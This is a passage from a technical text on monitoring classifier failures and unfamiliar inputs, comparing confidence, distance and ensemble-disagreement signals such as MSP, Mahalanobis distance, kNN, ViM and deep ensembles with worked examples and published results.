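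A developer can also choose T for its effect on ranking. In *RAT*, Yan and Weng (2025) chose the T that minimised AURC on validation data. Adding a temperature to MSP lowered the AURC of a WideResNet convolutional network from 0.050 to 0.045 on CIFAR-100. It made no difference on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

To check whether a better ranking is possible, Rabanser and Papernot suggest training a second model to predict whether the classifier will be right on each input. If the second model can't beat the classifier's own confidence, little ranking error remains for a new signal to remove.

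### Confidence far from the training data

Softmax probabilities always sum to one, so a classifier divides all of the probability among the classes it knows, even when an input belongs to a new class. It could spread the probability evenly, but Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks, a common type, instead concentrate it on one class when inputs are far from the training data.

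Their theorem concerns networks built from linear layers and the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, the logit of class *k* is a linear function of the input plus a constant:

z_k = v_k · x + a_k

Now multiply an input *x* by an ever larger number α, so that it moves away from the origin in a straight line. Each region is convex, which means that a straight line can't leave it and come back. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. In that last region, the gap between the logits of classes *k* and *j* is

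α (v_k − v_j) · x + (a_k − a_j)

The first term grows in proportion to α and the second stays fixed. The class with the largest value of v_k · x therefore leads every other class by a growing margin, and its probability approaches 1. The proof requires only that no two classes have the same vector *v* in that region, and the result holds for almost every direction.

With two classes, constants of zero and (v₁ − v₂) · x = 0.5, the confidence is 73% at α = 2, 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20. Temperature scaling does not solve the problem, because with T = 2 the input still reaches the same confidence at twice the distance.

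The theorem doesn't cover transformers, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear. It also assumes that inputs can grow without limit. A table cell with a wrong unit may be thousands of times too large, but pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues therefore measured the effect in image networks by scaling up random noise until the confidence reached 99.9%. For a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, the median scaling factor was 8.1. When they forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, 99.9% of them still received a confidence above 95%.

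They also tried to reduce this overconfidence by adding noise images to the training data and penalising confidence on them and on their most confidently classified variants. The CIFAR-10 classifier's average MSP on photographs of house numbers fell from 0.80 to 0.26, with no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training data, it stayed at 0.76. The retrained network still gave almost full confidence to noise that was scaled up far enough.

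Radial basis function networks behave differently. Their logits depend on the distance to stored training points, and Hein and colleagues proved that their class probabilities become nearly equal far from the data.

### Training choices that help or harm

Inflating all logits by the same factor acts like lowering the temperature, so it damages calibration more than ranking. A training method harms failure detection more if it changes the confidence of right and wrong predictions by different amounts.

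Label smoothing spreads a small share α of the target probability equally over all classes during training. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others, instead of 1 and 0. This stops the logits from growing without limit and often improves accuracy. But when Xia and colleagues trained image networks that differed only in α, more smoothing consistently made failure detection worse. With a tolerated selective risk of 1% on ImageNet, the smoothed networks could accept almost no predictions.

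Xia and colleagues trace the damage to the training gradient. Compared with ordinary training, label smoothing pushes the largest logit down with a strength of

α (1 − P_error) − α/K

where P_error is the true probability that the prediction is wrong. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the push is 0.095 for a prediction that is 95% likely to be right, but only 0.040 for one that is 40% likely to be right. Correct predictions therefore lose more confidence than errors do. If a network learned the smoothed targets perfectly, the ranking would survive, so the harm depends on the network fitting some inputs less well than others.

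A test on a mixture of ImageNet photographs and sketches of the same classes supports this explanation. At 10% coverage, the selective risk of a convolutional network, ResNet-50, was 1.8% with ordinary training and 5.2% with α = 0.1. Among the accepted sketches, which the network had not trained on, the error rate rose from 6.4% to 17.8%. Small tests on tables and film reviews showed an effect in the same direction, but it was weaker on tables.

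Logit normalisation largely reverses the damage from label smoothing without retraining. It subtracts the mean from the logits, divides them by their overall size and uses the largest result as the confidence. For example, the logits (2, −1, −1) and (2.18, −0.32, −1.86) both have an MSP of 0.91. Dividing each by its Euclidean length gives 0.82 for the first and 0.76 for the second, so the input with the higher maximum logit now ranks as riskier. This helps in a smoothed network because errors there tend to have higher maximum logits than correct predictions with the same MSP. Normalisation made little difference to networks trained without smoothing. Label smoothing is common in published training recipes, so it is worth checking whether a downloaded image network was trained with it before monitoring that network.

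Mixup trains a classifier on blends of two examples and their labels. In Yan and Weng's tests on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC of MSP from 0.90 to 0.93 for a WideResNet but lowered it from 0.92 to 0.90 for ResNet-110, a narrower and deeper network. It also reduced the accuracy of both networks.

Evidence on adversarial training is harder to interpret. This method trains a network on inputs that an algorithm has altered slightly to cause errors, so that the network learns to resist such attacks. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared several versions on CIFAR-10, using entropy as the signal. One version, TRADES, was more accurate under attack than the basic method (52.9% against 51.6%) but had a worse AUGRC (0.128 against 0.123). Higher accuracy should have lowered AUGRC, so entropy must have ranked errors less well. The paper's own method, which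 also trains the network to keep its uncertainty stable under attack, improved both accuracy and AUGRC when averaged over normal and attacked images.

The main comparison has no normally trained network, so it can't show whether adversarial training itself helps a monitor. Yan and Weng included one, but used alterations about thirty times smaller. When the signal was the network's resistance to small changes, adversarial training lowered the AURC of a WideResNet from 0.0041 to 0.0019. It did not improve AUROC for ResNet-18, a smaller network.

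### Confidence from resistance to small changes

The robust radius is the size of the smallest change to an input that alters the predicted class, measured by the largest change to any single pixel value. An input with a small radius lies close to the boundary between two classes, where errors are more common. The radius contains information that the logits lack. If the top two logits differ by 2 and the gap closes at a rate of 400 per unit of pixel change, the radius is about 0.005. At a rate of 2,000, the radius is only 0.001, although MSP may be the same.

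Finding the exact radius is impractical for large networks, so Yan and Weng estimate it in two ways. Both use the gradient to determine which way to change each pixel to weaken the prediction. The slower method moves the input in this direction and uses a binary search to find where the prediction flips. The faster one measures how quickly each logit changes over one tiny step and calculates where another class's logit would become the largest.

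They combine the signal with Radius Aware Training (RAT). If the network classifies a training example correctly, RAT alters the input to increase the loss, as in adversarial training, which pushes the class boundary further away. If the network gets the example wrong, RAT alters the input to reduce the loss. Training then does less to correct mistakes that are already near the boundary, so they stay near it. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 (lower is better), with the radius estimated by binary search.

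| Data and network | Ordinary training, MSP | Mixup, MSP | RAT, MSP | RAT, robust radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 4.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 50.4 | 43.2 | 41.1 | 39.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 76.7 | 83.9 | 69.2 | 67.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 69.7 | not tested | 65.0 | 71.9 |

The gains on small photographs are substantial but did not carry over to ImageNet, where the robust radius did worse than MSP from the same network. RAT with MSP did improve AURC on ImageNet, but accuracy also rose, from 76.2% to 77.3%, while AUROC barely changed (0.864 to 0.868). Most of the AURC gain therefore seems to come from a better classifier rather than a better ranking.

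It is also unclear how much the special treatment of wrong predictions contributes. The RAT networks were also trained with mixup, which helps the WideResNet even when used alone. In a direct comparison on CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training had an AURC of 1.9 on the same scale, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the difference from RAT's 1.6 may be due to chance.

The binary search processed 60 images per second, while the faster estimate processed 825 with a similar AURC. MSP processed 952, but Yan and Weng's version includes an optional gradient step, so plain MSP may be faster than this. The binary search and the faster estimate both need the network's gradients, which a monitor with black-box access does not have.

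### Confidence from several layers

MSP also ignores everything that happens before the final layer. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, propose a signal called MACS, which checks whether earlier layers support the final prediction. It works on an existing network in four steps:

1. For each chosen layer, MACS compresses the numbers entering the layer into a short vector and sorts the vectors from the training data into clusters.
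2. It records how often each class occurs in each cluster. For a new input, the clusters then give an estimated probability for every class at every layer.
3. It arranges these estimates in a grid, with one column per layer, and builds a typical grid for each class from training images that the network classified correctly and confidently.
4. The confidence is the cosine similarity between the new input's grid and the typical grid for the predicted class.

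Capelli and colleagues tested MACS on CIFAR-100 with VGG16, an older convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer. The table gives AUROC for three tasks. The attack, PGD, changes images slightly to cause confident errors, and the test includes only attacks that succeeded.

| Task | VGG16, MSP | VGG16, MACS | ViT-B/16, MSP | ViT-B/16, MACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on ordinary test images | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
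| Images of unfamiliar scenes | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| PGD attacks | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.87 |

MACS is worse than MSP at detecting ordinary errors on both networks. It is clearly better at detecting attacks that produce confident errors, which MSP detects hardly better than chance. It also separated corrupted images from clean ones better than MSP, although that test did not check whether the predictions on corrupted images were wrong.

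MACS needs the training data during setup and access to the network's internal layers at runtime. With MACS running, a prediction takes 3.8 times as long as normal on VGG16 and 1.95 times as long on ViT-B/16.

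## Signals that measure distance from the training data

A neural network can classify an input with almost full confidence even if the input resembles nothing in its training data, as Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks. Distance signals are meant to detect such inputs by comparing each new input with stored information about the training data. *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (2026) states the core assumption that unfamiliar inputs should lie far from the training data in feature space.

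Some differences between inputs appear in a classifier's features but not in its logits. ResNet-50 computes 1,000 logits from 2,048 features, so the features can change in at least 1,048 directions without changing any logit. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment that heavily altered images while changing their features only in such directions. The altered images looked like none of the training images, but the network still classified them with high confidence.

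Suppose a network has only two features. Class A has five training points, at (0, 0), (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Class B has the same pattern eight units to the right, centred on (8, 0). The classifier predicts A if the first feature is below 4 and B otherwise. Three new inputs arrive:

- an ordinary member of class A, at (1, 0)
- a distant input, at (0, 4)
- a misplaced member of class A, at (7, 0), in the middle of class B, which the classifier wrongly labels B

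### Distance to the class averages

The best-known distance signal comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. In its basic form it has three steps:

1. Run the training data through the network and average the features of each class *c* to get its mean μ_c.
2. Subtract from each training example the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from the results. This matrix records how much each feature varies and which features vary together.
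3. For a new input, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean and keep the smallest.

d_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ scales each distance relative to the usual spread in that direction. In the example, the variance is 1.6 horizontally and 0.4 vertically. The distant input therefore gets 4²/0.4 = 40, while a point at (−4, 0), at the same straight-line distance from the mean of class A, gets 4²/1.6 = 10.

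The method models each class as a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance for every class. Lee and colleagues justify this by showing that such distributions lead to class probabilities of the softmax form. This does not show that a softmax classifier's features are Gaussian, since the classifier can also work well when they are not. The basic version still improved on MSP, raising the OOD AUROC from 0.90 to 0.94 for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) as the unfamiliar images. Adding distances from earlier layers and a small gradient-based change to each input raised it to 0.99.

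Estimating a separate covariance matrix for each class takes far more data than estimating one shared matrix. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class and ResNet-18 has 512 features, so a single class's matrix could not be inverted. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (2021) found that detection on CIFAR-100 became much worse with separate matrices, and attributes this to the small samples.

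Relative Mahalanobis distance is a variant for unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble the training data. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, fit one more Gaussian to the whole training set, ignoring the labels, and subtract the distance to it:

relative distance = min_c d_c(x) − d₀(x)

The ordinary distance is a sum over all directions in feature space, most of which may be uninformative. In a network trained on CIFAR-100, images from CIFAR-10 stood out only in the 120 directions where the features varied most. If the network's 640 features were Gaussian, the other 520 directions would add about 520 to every distance, with a standard deviation of 32, and this variation can hide a real difference in the first 120. The subtraction removes most of this noise, and AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.81.

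The correction can also remove the evidence that an input is strange. In the two-dimensional example, the extra Gaussian has its mean at (4, 0), with a variance of 17.6 horizontally and 0.4 vertically. The vertical terms cancel, so the distant input has a relative distance of −0.91, lower than the ordinary input's 0.11. The correction suits new classes that differ from the old ones in the same ways the old ones differ from each other, but not inputs that are strange in some other way.

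### Distance to individual examples

A k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) signal requires no assumption about the shape of the classes. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, store the feature vector of every training example, scaled to length 1. For a new input, the monitor scales its features the same way and measures the distance to the *k*-th closest stored vector. The paper uses k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet.

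Kernel density estimation also stores every example. It places a bump, usually Gaussian, on each one and adds up their heights at the new input. A low total means few training examples are nearby. The developer has to choose the width of the bumps, which plays a similar role to *k*.

The kNN distance can itself be converted into a density. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, give the standard formula for *n* training points in *D* dimensions, where r_k is the distance to the *k*-th neighbour and v_D is the volume of a ball of radius 1:

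density = k / (n · v_D · r_kᴰ)

With 512 features, the density is about 10²¹ times lower at an input whose neighbours are 10% further away. Monitors therefore use the distance or the logarithm of the density, which rank inputs in the same order.

Jiang and colleagues' own signal, the Trust Score, also takes the prediction into account. For each class, the monitor can first discard the training examples in the sparsest regions, which may be outliers or mislabelled. It then computes

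Trust Score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

A score below 1 means that the input lies closer to another class than to the predicted one. The monitor needs only the predicted class and a set of labelled examples, so it works with black-box access and with classifiers that are not neural networks. Jiang and colleagues found that the score picked out errors better than the classifier's own confidence on small tables, but made little or no difference on high-dimensional images. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, a low score means the classifier probably disagrees with the best possible classifier. The prediction may still be correct, because even the best possible classifier makes errors where classes overlap.

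### What the network's features leave over

Residual methods assume that the features of familiar inputs lie close to a flat subspace with fewer dimensions than the full feature space. Wang and colleagues find the *D* directions in which the training features vary most. The residual is the length of the part of a new feature vector that lies outside these directions. *In or Out?* (2023) uses the suggested setting of *D* = 1,000 for networks with at least 2,048 features.

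The ViM signal multiplies the residual by a constant α and treats the result as the logit of an imaginary extra class. The constant makes this virtual logit as large, on average, as the highest real logit on training data. The signal is the probability that the softmax over all the logits gives the extra class. For an input with real logits of 4, 2 and 1, the signal is 0.10 if the virtual logit is 2 and 0.70 if it is 5. ViM ranks inputs in the same order as the sum of the virtual logit and the energy signal, so it already combines distance with confidence.

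An autoencoder is a second network that compresses an input into a short code and then tries to rebuild the input from the code. *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (2024) describes detectors that use the rebuilding error as their signal, assuming that the autoencoder will rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly. The autoencoder can work on raw inputs, without access to the classifier.

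### Results and costs

The next table gives the value of each signal at the three test points. The kNN signal uses k = 2 without scaling the features, the kernel density uses bumps with a standard deviation of 1, and the residual uses the horizontal axis as its subspace. Higher values mean more risk, except for the Trust Score.

| Signal | Ordinary (1, 0) | Distant (0, 4) | Misplaced (7, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
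| Mahalanobis | 0.63 | 40 | 0.63 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.11 | −0.91 | 0.11 |
| kNN distance | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Negative log kernel density | 3.5 | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Residual | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Trust Score (higher is safer) | 5 | 2.4 | 5 |

All of the signals except relative Mahalanobis separate the distant input from the others. None separates the misplaced input from the ordinary one, because the misplaced input is as close to the training points of class B as the ordinary one is to those of class A. The misplaced input has a Trust Score of 5 with the incorrect label B, but would have scored 0.2 with the correct label A. The monitor would therefore have accepted the incorrect label and rejected the correct one. Confidence would not separate these two inputs either, since they are equally far from the class boundary.

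The methods differ greatly in how much they store. The table gives figures for ResNet-50 and the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet.

| Signal | Stored | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | One mean per class, one matrix | 6 million |
| Relative Mahalanobis | The same, plus an overall mean and matrix | 10 million |
| kNN, kernel density, Trust Score | All training features | 2.6 billion |
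| ViM | The directions outside the subspace | 2 million |
| Autoencoder | A second network | Depends on its size |

kNN's large memory requirement is easy to reduce. When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the training features and lowered *k* to 10, detection was about as good as before. On their hardware, ResNet-50 with MSP took 7.0 milliseconds per image. The kNN signal took 10.3 milliseconds with all the features and 7.0 with 1% of them, while Mahalanobis distance took 35.8. According to Wang and colleagues, ViM adds about as much computation as the network's final layer.

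### Raw inputs and the density paradox

Measuring distance on raw inputs avoids any dependence on the classifier's features, but pixel distances between images are a poor measure of how much their content differs. Even elaborate models of pixel density can fail to detect unfamiliar images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a generative model that computes an exact density for any image, on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow gave images of house numbers a much higher density than new photographs from CIFAR-10.

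They measured this in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher density. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 and house numbers 2.39, a gap of about 3,300 bits per image. Stopping the training early did not help, and two other kinds of generative model showed the same effect. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher density to CIFAR-10 images. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the problem arises particularly when the unfamiliar data are simpler than the training data.

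Examples can be rare near a point where the density is high. For example, a Gaussian with 3,072 independent dimensions (the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image), each with a variance of 1, has its highest density at the centre. But nearly all samples lie about 55 units away, because there is so much more space at that distance. The centre, which might correspond to a plain grey image, has a higher density than any sample but resembles none of them.

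In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) test whether the density a generative model assigns to an input is typical of the training data, treating unusually high densities as suspicious as well as unusually low ones. The test succeeded in several difficult cases, but it can't detect unfamiliar inputs that have the same density as familiar ones.

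### Feature collapse

Features usually describe the content of an image better than pixels do, but a network trained to separate classes can lose information that doesn't help with that task. If it loses the information that distinguishes an unfamiliar input from a familiar one, both can end up with the same features. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) concludes that this problem, called feature collapse, makes out-of-distribution (OOD) detection from such features impossible.

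In the two-dimensional example, the classifier uses only the horizontal position, so a network could discard the vertical position without making more mistakes on the training data. The distant input at (0, 4) would then have a single feature, 0, which is the mean of class A. Its Mahalanobis distance would be zero, lower than that of the ordinary input.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* shows the same failure with photographs. A ResNet-18 trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks produced much the same features for dogs as for cats, because its training had never required it to distinguish them. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

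One remedy is to make the network roughly preserve distances. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, use a bi-Lipschitz constraint, which requires two positive constants L₁ and L₂ such that, for any two inputs,

L₁ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ ‖x − x′‖

The lower limit stops different inputs from collapsing onto the same features, and the upper limit stops small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. In practice, both limits are approximated with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and with a cap on how much each layer can stretch its input.

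With CIFAR-10 as the training data and house numbers as the unfamiliar images, one distance-aware classifier had an AUROC of 0.498 without the constraint and 0.959 with it. A second classifier's AUROC rose from 0.876 to 0.958. The comparison also changed the network, from VGG-19 to a WideResNet, so the constraint may not account for all of the improvement. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) attributes most of the protection to the residual connections. It also found that training a network to reconstruct its inputs did not prevent collapse, and that forcing it to keep irrelevant features, such as the colour of a digit, could make OOD detection worse.

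A developer can look for collapse by comparing the densities of familiar inputs with those of a particular set of unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that if the two ranges do not overlap, the unfamiliar inputs in that set have not collapsed. The comparison does not show whether other unfamiliar inputs have collapsed.

Even when the features contain the necessary information, a distance signal may give it too little weight. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* also tested four ImageNet networks, using whatever number of feature directions best separated each unfamiliar dataset. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped with one dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know what the unfamiliar inputs will look like cannot choose them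 in advance.

### Feature scaling

The length of feature vectors can affect a distance signal as much as their direction does. Two vectors 60 degrees apart are 10 units apart if both have length 10, but 2 units apart if both have length 2. Sun and colleagues found that familiar images tended to have longer feature vectors than unfamiliar ones, and so could lie far from each other. Scaling all vectors to length 1 cut kNN's false positive rate on ImageNet from about 99% to 38%. This rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a monitor accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

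*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) shows that feature vector length also explains why Mahalanobis distance works well on some networks and badly on others. SwinV2-B, an accurate image transformer, had a false positive rate of 58% on the unfamiliar dataset NINCO, while a less accurate transformer had 31%. The lengths of SwinV2-B's feature vectors varied widely, both within and between classes. They would be nearly equal within each class if the features were Gaussian with a shared covariance matrix. Images with short feature vectors got low distances whether or not they were familiar. Plain black or single-colour images often produce short vectors, so the signal could miss them.

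Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance matrix and the distances. It has no settings to tune and requires no retraining. SwinV2-B's false positive rate on NINCO fell to 31%. Across 44 ImageNet networks and five unfamiliar datasets, the average rate fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, with improvements on all but three networks. On two of those three, the feature vectors' lengths already varied roughly as the Gaussian model predicts. On three networks, Mahalanobis++ also passed all 17 tests that use simple synthetic images, whereas the ordinary distance had failed between 5 and 14 of them.

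These results also change the comparison between Gaussian and neighbour-based signals. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Sun and colleagues reported average false positive rates of 55% for kNN and 87% for Lee and colleagues' Gaussian method, but they scaled the features only for kNN. In Müller and Hein's larger comparison, kNN averaged 48.9%, worse than either version of Mahalanobis distance. A Gaussian on scaled features is therefore a sensible first choice for image networks, although the best signal varies with the network.

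### Novelty is not the same as error

Distance signals, including those of Lee and colleagues and Sun and colleagues, are meant to recognise inputs from outside the training distribution. A member of class A that looks exactly like class B is not such an input, so the example may seem an unfair test. That objection is reasonable, but it limits what we can conclude from good OOD results, as Guérin and colleagues warned.

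Overlapping classes show the difference between novelty and error more clearly than the misplaced input does, because here low confidence correctly warns of a likely error. If class B moves closer, so that its mean is at (3, 0), a new input at (1.5, 0) is halfway between the classes and the classifier can only guess. MSP falls to 50%, its lowest possible value. The Mahalanobis distance is 1.4, less than the average of 2 between a training point and the mean of its own class, so the input looks normal by that measure.

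Distance is more useful for detecting new classes and faulty inputs, for which a confident prediction may be meaningless. A large distance shows that an input's features are unusual, but a small distance is weaker evidence that the input is normal, because feature collapse can place unusual inputs close to the training data. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that distance methods easily detect images very different from the training data but do worse on similar ones.

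Distance can still help detect failures if errors are concentrated where training examples are sparse, which depends on the data. In *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*, Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025) scored signals on a scale where 0 is random rejection and 1 is perfect. For diagnoses from outpatient records, Mahalanobis distance scored −0.06 and maximum softmax probability scored 0.40. For predicting deaths from hospital notes, they scored 0.37 and 0.38. A developer therefore needs labelled errors from the intended task to test whether distance adds anything to confidence, and should otherwise use it only as a separate check for unfamiliar inputs.

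## Signals from disagreement between several predictions

Disagreement signals assume that networks which differ only by chance will agree on familiar inputs, where the training data determine the answer, but may disagree on unfamiliar ones.

A monitor with several predictions can measure how much they differ, or it can average them and compute an ordinary confidence signal such as MSP from the average. Much of the benefit of ensembles comes from the averaging.

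### Ways to obtain several predictions

A deep ensemble is a set of networks, called members, with the same architecture and training data. Each member starts from different random weights and processes the training examples in a different order, which is usually enough to make the trained networks differ.

Bagging also varies the data by training each member on a random sample drawn with replacement from the training set. A sample as large as the original contains about 63% of the distinct examples. Bagging works well for small models such as the trees in a random forest, but Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, cite evidence that it can harm ensembles of large neural networks.

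Monte Carlo dropout runs a single network repeatedly, switching off random units each time. Many networks already use dropout during training, so the method often requires no extra training.

A last-layer ensemble attaches several final layers, called heads, to one shared backbone, which consists of the layers that compute the features. In ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, one head takes about 2 million multiplications and the backbone about 4 billion, so nine extra heads add less than 1% to the total.

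BatchEnsemble members share most of their weights, unlike the members of a deep ensemble, but still differ in every layer. Each member multiplies a shared weight matrix, entry by entry, by the outer product of two vectors of its own. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the shared matrix has a million weights and each member adds only 2,000.

Test-time augmentation changes the input rather than the network, for example by flipping or shifting an image. The table shows what each method requires to make *k* predictions.

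| Method | What varies | Training | Runtime | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Starting weights, order of examples | k networks | k passes | k networks |
| Bagging | The same, plus the training sample | k networks | k passes | k networks |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Which units are off | 1 network | k passes | 1 network |
| Last-layer ensemble | Final layer | 1 backbone, k heads | 1 pass, k heads | 1 backbone, k heads |
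| BatchEnsemble | A small pattern in each layer | 1 network, sometimes for longer | k passes | Slightly over 1 network |
| Test-time augmentation | The input | Nothing extra | k passes | 1 network |

BatchEnsemble saves memory but not computation. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), which presents a software library for these methods, includes a comparison in which a single network needed 23 billion operations, BatchEnsemble and a deep ensemble each needed 93 billion, and Monte Carlo dropout needed 233 billion. Packed-Ensembles, which divide one network into several narrower ones, needed only slightly more than the single network.

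### Splitting the entropy

The entropy of an ensemble's average prediction has two parts, one from uncertainty within the members and one from differences between them. Let pₘ(c) be the probability that member *m* gives to class *c*, and let p̄(c) be the average over all M members. The total entropy is

H(p̄) = −Σ_c p̄(c) log p̄(c) = −(1/M) Σₘ Σ_c pₘ(c) log p̄(c)

The second form replaces the first p̄(c) with the average it stands for. The average entropy of the members is

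A = −(1/M) Σₘ Σ_c pₘ(c) log pₘ(c)

Subtracting A from the total gives the disagreement:

D = H(p̄) − A = (1/M) Σₘ Σ_c pₘ(c) log [pₘ(c) / p̄(c)]

For each member, the inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its prediction and the average. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two are identical. D is therefore zero only when all members give the same probabilities.

The standard formula splits total uncertainty into an aleatoric part, A, and an epistemic part, D. D is the mutual information between the label and the unknown choice of member.

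The table applies the formulas to three members and two classes, with entropy in bits.

| Members' probabilities for the first class | Average | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.667 | 0.918 | 0 | 0.918 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.881 | 0.606 | 0.275 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0 |

With two classes, three members that are certain but contradict each other reach slightly less than one bit in total, because they can't split evenly. With three classes and each member certain of a different one, D would be log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits.

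### Why disagreement alone misses errors

If three well-calibrated members all assign a probability of 50% to each of two classes, the prediction will be wrong half the time, even though D is zero. Total entropy, which includes both parts, is at its maximum.

*Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (Bernardino and Aparicio, 2026) measured the effect of this in a simulation with no trained networks. Each member's logit was the sum of a fixed term favouring the true class, an ambiguity term shared by all members, and its own noise. Most settings had larger noise for 40% of the cases, to represent shifted inputs. In all 40 main settings, reviewing the 10% of cases with the highest disagreement caught fewer errors than reviewing the 10% with the highest total entropy, by 13 to 65 percentage points.

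Adding members widened the gap. When noise was six times as large on shifted inputs, disagreement fell 13 points short with three members and 57 points short with fifty. Averaging cancels the members' separate noise, so most of the remaining errors come from the ambiguity they share, which does not make them disagree.

Bernardino and Aparicio also proved a limit on what disagreement can add. Suppose the average logit is known. Learning whether the input is shifted then changes the probability of an error by at most

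0.23 (τ₁² − τ₀²) / (M s²)

where τ₁ and τ₀ are the standard deviations of the noise on shifted and ordinary inputs, and *s* is that of the shared ambiguity. With τ₀ = 0.3, τ₁ = 0.9 and s = 0.5, the limit is 22 percentage points for three members and 2 for thirty. The proof covers ensembles that average logits, while the simulation averaged probabilities. Real members may also differ in less regular ways than this model allows.

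### When members make the same mistake

If five members each misread 10% of road signs and their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on only one sign in 100,000. But members usually share their training data. If one member learns from mislabelled photographs to read a temporary sign as "speed limit 80", the others will probably learn the same error. Bagging does not solve this, because a type of sign missing from the training set is also missing from every sample drawn from that set.

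Ensemble members that share weights can be almost identical. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured disagreement between members on ordinary test images, heavily corrupted ones and photographs of house numbers.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Disagreement, ordinary | Disagreement, corrupted | Disagreement, house numbers | OOD AUROC, house numbers |
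|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | – | – | – | 0.893 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.022 | 0.088 | 0.122 | 0.884 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.888 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.037 | 0.176 | 0.277 | 0.924 |

BatchEnsemble's members hardly disagreed even on house numbers, and its other results were close to those of a single network. Its inventors had reported better results with larger networks and longer training. In the deep ensemble, disagreement made up only a third of the total entropy on house numbers (0.277 of 0.829). The rest came from uncertainty in the individual members' predictions.

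Last-layer ensembles have a similar weakness. When the backbone is fixed, training a linear head is a convex problem, so heads with different starting weights move towards the same solution. Gillis and Spadon (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, tried to keep the heads apart by penalising similar weights. This made the weights very different, but the variance between the heads' predictions on ordinary images was still only 0.00005, compared with 0.0221 for a deep ensemble.

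A penalty on similar activations worked better, raising the variance to 0.0093. It also lowered the calibration error from 0.135 to 0.090, though the deep ensemble's error was lower still, at 0.035. On a ResNet-18, a stronger backbone, this penalty raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.892 to 0.912.

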